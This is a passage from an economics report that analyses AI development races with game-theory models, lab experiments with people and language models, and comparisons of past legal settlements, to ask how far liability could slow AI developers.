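| Value of AGI, V | Deploying while the rival waits | Waiting while the rival deploys | Both rushing | Both waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −6.5 | −10 | −8.25 | 0 |
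| 15 | 2.5 | −10 | −3.75 | 0 |
| 25 | 11.5 | −10 | 0.75 | 0 |

When V = 15, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by rushing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither rushed. When V = 5, which is inside the suicide region, a developer does best to do whatever it expects its rival to do. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other's commitment.

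*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds the same switch in a simpler game. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a stag hunt once the probability of doom exceeds 10 percent, and the threshold falls to 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat if it is sure the other will comply, so an agreement to pause needs no punishment for cheating. The difficulty is assuring each side that the other will comply.

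Tan discusses a similar result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while in his the race is under way and the rival accelerates by default. His conclusion that developers will deploy at a loss therefore depends on each expecting the other to go ahead, as well as on D cancelling out.

Adding liability to the table gives a different reading of the 2D rule, though this inference is not in either work. With a liability of 100, equal to D, mutual waiting is an equilibrium up to V = 23.3, so the rivals can hold back wherever deployment would leave them worse off in total. They might still rush once V passes 12.2 if they distrust each other. With a liability of 200, they have no reason to rush below 23.3, even if they distrust each other. But mutual waiting then remains an equilibrium up to 34.4, well past the point at which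 deployment becomes worthwhile.

### A race that firms can stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask when firms would stop without an agreement.

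In one model, two firms improve a technology at the same steady speed until each chooses to stop for good. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The rate at which disaster arrives, called the hazard, depends on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

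A firm whose rival has stopped keeps going as long as the rate at which progress raises its profits exceeds the hazard rate. If progress raises profits by 50 percent a year, for example, the firm stops when the hazard reaches 50 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if firms see each other stop immediately, two competing firms never go beyond the point at which either would stop under this rule. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice, make the same calculation and stop too.

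In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard makes firms stop earlier, whereas in Tan's model a larger catastrophe has no effect. The main reason for the difference is that a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can reduce the danger by holding back, because its rival follows its example. Tan's developer cannot, because its rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of disaster. Firms also lose less by coming second in Fudenberg and Koh's model, since a firm that has fallen behind still earns something.

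The result offers little reassurance about safety, since a hazard of 50 percent a year is very high. The firms consider only their own profits, not the harm to everyone else. They also need to be able to see each other stop. In one numerical example, with time measured in years, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium if news that a rival has stopped takes more than 15 years to arrive on average.

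Distrust is a more serious problem than slow news. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival may be irrational and never stop. With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 percent. Between 9 and 17 percent, the firms may stop together at once or race to disaster. Faster news does not always help, because it gives each firm a reason to keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped.

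*Racing to Ruin* does not include liability. Fudenberg and Koh come closest in a footnote to their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which says that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account. Still, the effect of damages in the earlier model can be inferred from its equations. Suppose every firm still developing when disaster strikes must also pay damages equal to a fraction m of the value of its future profits. A firm that would have stopped at a hazard of 50 percent a year now stops at 50/(1 + m) percent. That is 25 percent if damages equal the value of its future profits, and about 45 percent if they are a tenth of it.

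Damages could also partly replace trust between firms, because a firm that has stopped would not owe them. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, disaster takes about a year to arrive on average while racing continues. A firm whose rival will never stop can expect about 1.18 years' worth of its current profit if it keeps racing and 0.74 if it stops. If every firm still developing had to pay damages of more than about 0.37 of a year's profit, the firm would be better off stopping alone. If only the firm that caused the disaster had to pay, and each firm was equally likely to cause it, damages would have to exceed about 0.74 of a year's profit.

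A firm would have to pay these damages from its other assets, since the disaster has already ended its profits. Damages would also be a weaker deterrent if the danger remained after development stopped, as it might if existing systems were unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would then stop only when further progress raised the hazard quickly enough, and that a higher existing risk could prolong the race by leaving them with less to protect. Damages would deter firms only from adding to the risk, because they would be liable for a disaster caused by their existing systems whether they stopped or not.

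## How much speed comes from the prize and how much from unpaid risk

A racing developer has two reasons to go faster than it and its rivals would if they chose a speed together. Speed improves its chance of winning the prize, and much of the danger that speed creates falls on others. Liability can make the developer pay for that danger, but it doesn't shrink the prize. So how much liability can slow a race depends on how much each reason contributes, and Gan gives illustrative numbers for both.

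### Contests and patent races

Economists studied patent races long before AI races. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm spends money to raise the rate at which it might succeed, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. A firm's probability of winning is its own rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates. With three equal firms, each wins a third of the time, and a firm that doubles its rate wins half the time. This formula is a contest success function, like those in the AI models. When more firms enter, each spends less, but the first success still comes sooner on average. Each firm also spends more than would be best for the firms as a group, because part of its gain comes from reducing its rivals' chances of winning. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also find that competition in research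 can push innovation past the socially best level.

Haste in an AI race can cause a disaster as well as waste money. In Gan's model, three labs go through a "takeoff period", which runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for research that makes its AI more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three would have earned.

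If there is no catastrophe, every lab gets a business of equal value, and one lab also wins a prize worth three times as much as its business. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how strongly the market rewards being early. With Gan's κ of 0.075, a year's head start multiplies the odds by 2.5, so a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time. The race is therefore far from winner-take-all. A lab that arrives late might still win, for example because customers can switch to a later model.

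### When a lab accepts a month's delay

Slowing down gives safety research more time to make progress before AI reaches each level of capability, but the labs also spend more months running systems that might fail. Gan combines these effects in the value of a month, V, the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard (the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the takeoff period). When the labs put half their computing power into capability research, V is 8.3 percent, so if they all took a month longer, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent.

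A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to earn, which Gan sets at half. (V and π had other meanings in Tan's model.)

For one lab, a month's delay costs 0.25 percent of its expected earnings, because they arrive later. The delay also lowers its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth one and a half times the lab's expected earnings, so this costs it another 2.5 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent. The hazard falls at only one of the three labs, so the total hazard falls by a third of V. The delay is worthwhile only if a third of V is at least 2.75 percent, so V must be at least 8.25 percent.

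Three labs deciding together would count the whole reduction in hazard, and delaying together would not change anyone's odds of winning. They would accept another month whenever V was at least 0.25 percent. The racing labs' higher hurdle has three parts:

- discounting: 0.25 percent
- the hazard externality, the part of the risk that falls on others and that a lab therefore ignores: 0.5 percent
- the contest for the prize: 7.5 percent

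The last figure is less informative than it looks, because Gan did not measure how strongly the market rewards a head start. He assumed that racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research and calculated that a month was then worth 8.3 percent. Discounting and the hazard externality accounted for only 0.75 percent, so he set κ high enough for the contest to account for the rest. The split therefore shows how strongly the market would have to reward a head start for labs to race that fast at that level of danger.

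### Removing one force at a time

A more useful comparison removes each force and recalculates how fast the labs go:

| | Hurdle for another month of delay | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
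| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figure of 37 months follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates, though he does not state it. His common rule sets the same research share for every lab and maximises their joint earnings. It leaves out consumers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm, so it is not the best rule for society. It may also be hard to sustain for almost six years. If the rule can delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent.

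Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if each lab already counts all the hazard it adds, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply, so removing either makes the other much less harmful. A racing lab gains 2.75 percent from each month it saves but counts only a third of the hazard, so it slows down only if delay is three times as valuable. Averaged over the two orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the gap and the hazard externality 35 percent.

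Gan finds that complete openness would remove both the prize and the unpaid risk as reasons to race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would raise the danger at all of them, so each would take the full hazard into account. Partial openness could have the opposite effect, as in Weil's example of a developer whose publications make the leader rush. Gan also warns that delayed publication, private research and foreign rivals would bring back some of the incentive to race.

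### What liability could achieve

The second row of the table can serve as a model of well-enforced liability, though this is not Gan's interpretation. Liability would leave the prize in place but make each lab pay for the hazard it adds. The risk would then fall from 75 to 33 percent, which closes about 61 percent of the gap. The common rule, with its 12-month limit, reduces the risk by less.

With three labs, making a lab account for the full hazard means charging it damages of about twice its own loss. The lab would owe this money just after the catastrophe had destroyed everything it expected to earn, and it would have to pay only if a court still existed to enforce the debt.

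Partial liability would still help. If each lab counted 1.65 times its own loss instead of 3 times, its hurdle would be 5 percent, which on Gan's figures corresponds to a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. About a third of full damages would therefore achieve about half of the reduction in risk. Every increase in damages helps here, unlike in the simple race between evenly matched rivals who know their positions.

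The 33 percent figure includes only the labs' own potential losses. Liability to outside victims would slow them further. If outsiders lost ten times as much as the three labs combined, and each lab also took that whole loss into account, the hurdle would fall to 0.25 percent and the risk to 6 percent, the same as under the common rule. A real catastrophe could easily do that much harm, but no lab could pay for it.

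### Why liability does more in a less dangerous race

These figures all assume a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. That number and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as a scenario, not an estimate. When he lowers the chance to 25 percent, making each lab count all its hazard closes about 80 percent of the gap, compared with 69 percent for removing the contest, and reduces the risk to about 8 percent.

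This is because Gan uses the contest to explain whatever part of the labs' assumed speed the other factors don't. When the race is less dangerous, a month of delay is worth 1.7 percent instead of 8.3. Discounting and the hazard externality still contribute 0.75 percent, so the contest has to supply only about 1 percent. Unpaid risk therefore explains a larger share of the speed, and liability can do more to slow the labs. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is about 11.8 percent, discounting and unpaid risk explain all of the assumed speed. Below that, the model predicts that labs would race faster than Gan assumes, even with no contest.

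This result depends on holding the labs' speed fixed. It seems at least as natural to assume that the contest keeps its original strength as the danger falls, since the way customers reward a head start need not depend on the danger. Gan makes a similar point about the length of the takeoff period. A lab that counted all its hazard would still require a month to be worth 2.75 percent. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, Gan's equations imply that a month is never worth that much at any speed. The labs would put every available chip into capability research with or without this liability, and only damages to outsiders could slow them. A low level of danger therefore favours liability only if the reward for being early is also modest.

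### Spending more on safety

Gan fixes each lab's safety effort, so his model shows how liability might affect speed but not care. He has to fix it because customers bring in no revenue in the model, so a lab free to choose would move all the computing power that serves them into safety research. Real labs would lose income by doing that.

Gan does test what happens when every lab has to devote more computing power to safety. Raising the share from 5 to 25 percent reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, even though the labs respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. Making safety research more productive also reduces the risk, though the labs offset between 26 and 34 percent of the gain by racing faster. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to voluntary safety controls and audits,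 may lower risk, but each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. A negligence rule that required more safety research but ignored haste would have the same weakness. Damages that depended on the harm would at least give a lab a reason to slow down as well.

### More labs, or one lab that slows alone

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Each new lab gives the others one more rival to beat and reduces how much of its own hazard each lab counts. Full liability would remove most of this effect by making each lab count all the hazard it adds. Each lab's hurdle would then stay between 2.5 and 2.75 percent with two to five labs, and the chance of catastrophe would stay at around a third. But the damages required would grow with the number of labs, because each lab would be liable for the losses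 of more rivals.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms there are. Firms with few competitors may use extra resources to make their systems safer (UChicago Harris, 2026). Above the critical number, where firms race even at an expected loss, more resources increase the risk. Although the paper does not draw this conclusion, the result implies that judgments and insurance premiums that reduce firms' resources during the race could make a concentrated industry less safe, unless the threat of further damages outweighed the loss of resources.

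They also find that a firm can benefit from a credible commitment to go slowly, because its rivals slow down in response. Heavy exposure to damages might work as such a commitment. In Gan's baseline, however, rivals do not respond to a slight slowdown by one lab. If one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That drop is about a quarter of the one the common rule achieves. Gan's formulas imply that the slow lab would finish about four years behind, and that its chance of winning would fall from a third to about 1 percent.

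### Using damages to offset the prize

Firms that compensate everyone they harm may still move too fast, so Baumann and Heine suggest punitive damages. Gan's equations give an idea of how large these would have to be. A lab that bears the full cost of its hazard has a hurdle of 2.75 percent, compared with 0.25 percent under the common rule. To match that rule, damages would have to make each lab count 11 times the actual loss. In the less dangerous scenario, with the contest refitted, the multiple is about 2.3. Neither multiple changes if outside victims' losses also count, as long as the common rule counts them too.

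Labs could not pay multiples of that size after a catastrophe that had already destroyed their earnings. Such payments are more plausible after the product accidents that Baumann and Heine study, because the firm survives them.

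## How people and language models behave when the winner bears the risk

In the models so far, developers calculate what winning is worth and act accordingly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play a simple race in which only the winner risks a setback, which takes everything they have earned. This loss roughly represents a ruinous court judgment.

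### The rules of the game

Two strangers recruited online each play a company in a technological race. In every round, each chooses a safe step, which advances the company by 1, or an unsafe step, which advances it by 1.5. An unsafe step also earns more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival's step is safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival's step is unsafe. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end gets 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie get 50 each.

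The winner then risks a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of the winner's steps that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a 60 percent maximum, a winner that took unsafe steps half the time has a 30 percent chance of a setback. Players who tie also face this risk, but a loser keeps its earnings from the rounds however many unsafe steps it took.

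Two players who always choose safe steps can expect 59 points each. Two who always choose unsafe steps can expect 61 each at the 10 percent cap, 27 at the 60 percent cap and 7 at the 90 percent cap, so both would gain from mutual safety at the two higher caps. But mutual safety is hard to sustain, because a single unsafe step turns a tie into a win. Even at the 90 percent cap, that step adds only about 12 percentage points of risk on average and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 97.

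Fernández Domingos and Han also consider players who copy their rival's last move. At the 10 and 60 percent caps, equilibrium play is unsafe throughout. At the 90 percent cap, the only equilibrium among their four strategies is to start safe and then copy, because coming second can earn more than winning. A player who does this against a rival who is always unsafe stays half a step behind, never faces the draw and expects 16.6 points, while the winner expects 11.8.

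### What people did

The 338 people in the main analysis chose unsafe steps 64.0 percent of the time at the 10 percent cap, 55.8 percent at the 60 percent cap and 56.4 percent at the 90 percent cap. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but the participants did not. The difference in means was −0.027 standard deviations, which is close to zero. With a sample of this size, though, the experiment could still have missed a reduction in unsafe choices of about 5 percentage points at the higher cap.

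The researchers added the 10 percent cap after seeing the first results. The 10 percent group differed from the 60 and 90 percent groups with effect sizes of 0.341 and 0.323, which are small to moderate. These differences are uncertain because the three groups played at different times, and 69 percent of the 10 percent group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The differences are no longer statistically significant in regressions that allow for nationality, age, sex, attitude to risk and the influence of paired players on each other.

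People seemed to respond more to their rival than to the cap. The odds of an unsafe step were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just taken one. This link is weaker in a regression that lets each pair have its own typical level of unsafe play, so some of the apparent imitation may reflect lasting differences between pairs.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first choice. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, by contrast, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were more likely to make another. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned any of these analyses in advance, and they caution against reading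 the results as causal.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game, with the same steps, prize and draw. The table compares the rates of unsafe steps for five models and for people, to the nearest percent. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
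| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The higher caps made the three Gemini models act more safely but had no clear effect on the two OpenAI models. Claude Opus 5, which Pham and colleagues tested separately, almost always took unsafe steps when the risk was low and almost never did when it was high.

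Individual models behaved much more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of 760 players' races into eleven common patterns, and found all eleven among the human players. Three patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5 nano's races, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4 nano chose unsafe steps about as often as people in those rounds (54 percent compared with 56 percent), but more than half of its races fitted none of the patterns. The rival's last move best predicted what people did next, while the gap between the players best predicted what GPT-5 nano did.

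The models may not have understood the game well. Pham and colleagues quizzed a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated an expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. They ran the full audit only on this model, so the others may have understood more. Wording also mattered a great deal. Describing a model's company as run by a risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, predicted almost nothing about how they played.

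### How the setback compares with liability

A setback takes everything the winner has, as a court might do to a liable party. This deters a player only if the risk makes winning worth less than losing, which is the comparison behind break-even safety. If one player always takes unsafe steps and the other stays half a step behind, the winner has about 118 points before the draw and the follower about 17. Winning is therefore the better position unless the chance of a setback exceeds 86 percent, which is possible only under the 90 percent cap.

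The setback also resembles an accurate negligence rule, since a player who takes only safe steps never suffers one. Unlike a lawsuit, it doesn't depend on a victim finding a lawyer and proving causation, because nobody else is hurt. It always takes effect, without a court or delay, once the draw goes against the winner, and players can see their accumulated risk on the screen. Real damages would usually be a weaker threat. If a developer had a 90 percent chance of causing harm but escaped payment half the time, its chance of a setback would be only 45 percent, and a player facing that chance in this game would do better to race.

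The absence of victims could lead people to take more risk, because some who would gamble with their own £2 might hesitate to injure someone else.

In a real race, the runner-up can also be sued over its own products, but in the game the player who comes second faces no risk. Extending the draw to losers would not necessarily make play safer. At the 90 percent cap, a follower who stays half a step behind would then expect about 3.3 points instead of 16.6, which is less than the 6.8 expected from matching the unsafe rival and tying. As in Tan's model, players have little reason to let a rival go first when the loss falls on both.

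### When safe play spreads

*To regulate or not*, which Han co-wrote, replaces calculation with imitation. Developers in a large population race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones, but each has a probability p of a personal setback that wipes out its gains. If the final prize is much larger than any income along the way, the average payoffs per round, as multiples of the prize per round, are roughly:

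| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Safe play tends to displace unsafe play if it earns more in an evenly mixed population. Adding up each row gives the condition

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Developers do better as a group by all playing safe when the risk p exceeds 1 − 1/s. With s = 1.5, that happens above 33 percent, but safe play spreads only above 78 percent. Between those two levels, developers who copy one another end up playing unsafe, which leaves all of them worse off. If five developers compete in each race instead of two, safe play spreads only above 94 percent, because one unsafe competitor is enough to beat all the safe ones.

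If p is read as the chance of a judgment that takes all of the winner's gains, these conditions are demanding, and they are even harder to meet if the court can take only part of the gains. The payoffs depend on the expected share lost, so with two developers and s = 1.5, a court that took half of the gains could not make safe play spread even if it caught every unsafe winner.

The model includes another penalty, more like a product recall. In each round, others may find out that a developer is unsafe, and it then earns nothing from its products in that round. This hardly matters in a short race because it doesn't reduce the final prize. In a very long race, detection has a large effect because income along the way matters more than the prize. Without detection, under the paper's usual figures (products worth 4 per round to the two developers together, and safety costing each 1), consistently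 safe play spreads only if the setback risk exceeds 64 percent. If unsafe developers are found out in about half of all rounds, it spreads even with no setback risk. Frequent modest penalties might therefore lead companies that depend on current revenue to act safely, but not a company that expects one enormous prize soon.

Penalties can also make developers too cautious. In the long race without detection, developers who start safe and then copy their rival can displace unsafe ones once the setback risk exceeds 25 percent, although developers as a group would earn more by being unsafe until that risk reaches 50 percent. *To regulate or not* recommends encouraging risk-taking between those thresholds. But it counts only the developers' earnings, and harm to bystanders would make the extra caution more worthwhile.

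In the long race, safe play is harder to sustain if a setback also destroys the safe rival's earnings. The threshold rises from 25 percent to 50 percent if the rival loses everything too. In the short race, sharing the loss makes no difference, because a developer that has lost the race has almost no earnings to lose.

These results assume that every developer may race against every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulate developers who compete with and copy only their neighbours in a network. Arranging developers on a regular grid changes little. If a few developers have far more connections than the rest, unsafe play becomes less common in short races, and making those few permanently safe reduces it further. This gives only limited support to strict liability for the most prominent companies, whose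 example others would follow. The advantage of unequal networks depends on well-connected developers profiting from many races at once, and it largely disappears when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's earnings by its number of connections. Their networks also have about a thousand members, while a handful of frontier companies that all compete with one another are closer to the original model.

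### From small stakes to companies

The experiment weakens the optimistic assumption that people will slow down if winning could make them lose everything. Players at the 90 percent cap could see the rules and the risk, and they still took unsafe steps 56 percent of the time, though that is not far from what random choice would produce. A version of the four-strategy model in which developers strongly favour whatever earns more predicts 98 percent unsafe play at the 60 percent cap and 2 percent at the 90 percent cap. Fernández Domingos and Han have to add a lot of noise to the model to fit the human data. A company with lawyers and analysts might behave more like the version with little noise, which would make it more reckless than the players below the threshold and more careful above it.

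The small stakes also limit what the results can show about ruin. Players received a fixed £2 whatever happened in the race, so a setback cost them only part of a bonus. Most people have little reason to be cautious over such sums, so the weak effect of risk attitudes here does not show that temperament is unimportant when a founder is staking a whole company.

The experiment also cannot show how much of the unsafe play came from competition, because every player had a rival and unsafe steps paid more in each round regardless of who won. A single-player version would help separate these motives. Fernández Domingos and Han list liability among the extensions they would like tested. Testing it would require third parties who can be hurt and compensated, a chance that the injurer escapes payment, and players who start with different amounts to lose.

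## Expected damages beside the market value of winning

A developer deciding whether to test a model for another month has to compare how much the delay would reduce its expected liability with how much it would reduce its expected prize. A possible $20 billion judgment can therefore affect the decision even if the company expects to win a trillion-dollar prize.

### What a month's delay has to achieve

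Suppose the prize is worth $1 trillion, and a month's delay lowers a developer's chance of winning by 1.7 percentage points, as in Gan's baseline for three level labs. The delay then costs the developer $17 billion in expected winnings. Suppose also that the developer would certainly have to pay for a catastrophe, and that victims could collect $500 billion. Delay is worthwhile for the developer only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least 17/500, or 3.4 percentage points.

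More generally, a developer gains from waiting if

cut in risk × chance of having to pay × collectible sum

is greater than

cut in the chance of winning × prize.

The table keeps the 1.7 points and varies the rest.

| Prize | Collectible sum | Chance of having to pay | Cost of a month's delay | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | 100% | $17 billion | 3.4 points |
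| $1 trillion | $500 billion | 50% | $17 billion | 6.8 points |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | 50% | $17 billion | 34 points |
| $3 trillion | $500 billion | 50% | $51 billion | 20.4 points |
| $3 trillion | $100 billion | 50% | $51 billion | Impossible |
| $100 billion | $500 billion | 50% | $1.7 billion | 0.7 points |

If a developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent, expected liability is too small to justify the month of testing in the first row, even if the testing would make the system perfectly safe. At 10 percent, the testing would have to remove a third of the risk for the avoided liability to justify the delay.

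Three changes to the example greatly affect how much a month's wait must cut the risk to be worthwhile for the developer. By Gan's formula, a developer with a 95 percent chance of winning gives up only about 0.4 points of that chance by waiting, so the month costs it $3.6 billion and the risk has to fall by only 0.7 points. The cut needed is also smaller if a catastrophe would destroy the prize, because the developer then has its own reason to avoid one. With a one-in-three chance of winning, it would need a cut of about 2 points, provided it still had $500 billion to pay the judgment. Slow courts raise the cut needed. If the developer pays ten years later and discounts the future at 10 percent a year, $500 billion is worth only $193 billion today, and the cut needed rises to 8.8 points.

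### How much is winning worth?

The best public evidence of the market value of winning comes from Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, counting shares that employees and others have yet to receive (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The first trade, at $111.50, valued it at around $2 trillion (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The shares closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

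Its rivals are harder to value. OpenAI has no public share price, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out a listing this year as "ill-advised" amid concern about AI safety, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). SpaceX, which also develops AI, listed in June at about $1.77 trillion, but that figure includes its rocket business. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta each had a market value in the low trillions in mid-2025, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Much of that value comes from their advertising businesses, which they would keep if they lost the race.

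None of these figures is the prize itself. A share price is an average over the futures that investors can imagine, so it already allows for the chance of losing. Suppose Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion and investors think it has a one-in-three chance of winning. That price fits very different prizes, depending on how much the company would still be worth if it lost:

| Value if it loses | Value if it wins | Prize | Cost of a month's delay |
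|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4.5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $77 billion |
| $0.75 trillion | $3 trillion | $2.25 trillion | $38 billion |
| $1.4 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $0.3 trillion | $5 billion |

The first row describes a pure winner-take-all race, in which the prize is three times the market value. The middle row uses Gan's assumption that the prize is worth three times the business that every lab gets. In the last row, investors are mainly buying a good software business and the prize is only a fifth of the market value, so a high share price does not show that the prize is large.

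Anthropic's account of its position is closer to the first two rows. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, the company claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow development on its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the filing also warns that added safety testing could affect the company's competitive position. Lawyers fill such filings with every risk they can think of, so this is weak evidence of what managers believe. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe.

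A share price also leaves out anything the people in charge might want from winning besides money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its stockholders' interests with those of the people it affects. Its co-founders control 50.1 percent of the general vote. They could accept a delay that other shareholders would dislike, or decide that finishing first matters more than any financial calculation suggests.

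### The largest payments so far

Courts have never made anyone pay an amount as large as these prizes. The last column of the table below shows how much a month's delay would have to reduce the risk of a catastrophe to be worth its cost. It assumes that the delay costs $17 billion and that, if a catastrophe happened, the developer would be certain to pay the same amount as in that row's case.

| Case | Amount | Who paid, and on what terms | Cut in risk needed |
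|---|---|---|---|
| US tobacco settlement, 1998 | $206 billion | The four largest cigarette makers, to 46 states over the first 25 years | 8 points |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | About $65 billion | BP, including clean-up costs and fines | 26 points |
| Volkswagen diesel emissions, from 2015 | More than €30 billion | Volkswagen worldwide, including fines and buying back cars | About 50 points |
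| Opioids, 2022 | Up to $26 billion | Three drug distributors over 18 years and Johnson & Johnson over up to nine | 65 points |
| Roundup weedkiller, 2020 | Up to $10.9 billion | Bayer, to settle existing and future claims | Impossible |

Even these figures overstate the damages. BP, for instance, spent much of its total on fines and cleanup. The tobacco companies had decades to pay, and at a discount rate of 10 percent, 25 equal annual payments totaling $206 billion were worth about $75 billion at the start. The annual sums vary with cigarette sales, so the companies could raise prices and pass much of the cost on to smokers. A developer that expected to pay through a similar charge on future sales would expect to lose less than the headline figure.

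Anthropic's fully diluted value fell by roughly $260 billion between the first trade and the close on its first day as a public company, which is more than the face value of the tobacco settlement.

Past payments look larger when compared with the value of the companies that made them. BP was worth about $180 billion before the spill, so the accident cost it more than a third of its value. The same share of a $1.5 trillion company would be about $540 billion. A court might therefore impose damages of around $500 billion, as in the example, on a company of Anthropic's size, but only if the harm were many times greater than that of the worst oil spill in US waters.

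Settlements over AI have been much smaller. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per work for roughly 500,000 works, to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This was the largest known copyright settlement in US history at the time. It equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over five years to settle claims that it had collected facial data without consent. Neither case concerned an unsafe model. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several cases brought by families of teenagers who had died or come to harm, but they did not disclose the terms.

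### What a court could collect from a developer

Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, The Tech Portal reports. The company expected about $79.4 billion from its public offering, and it sold another $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Nvidia and other companies. The three amounts total about $237 billion. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors by the end of June, according to Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public*, and it still had most of that money.

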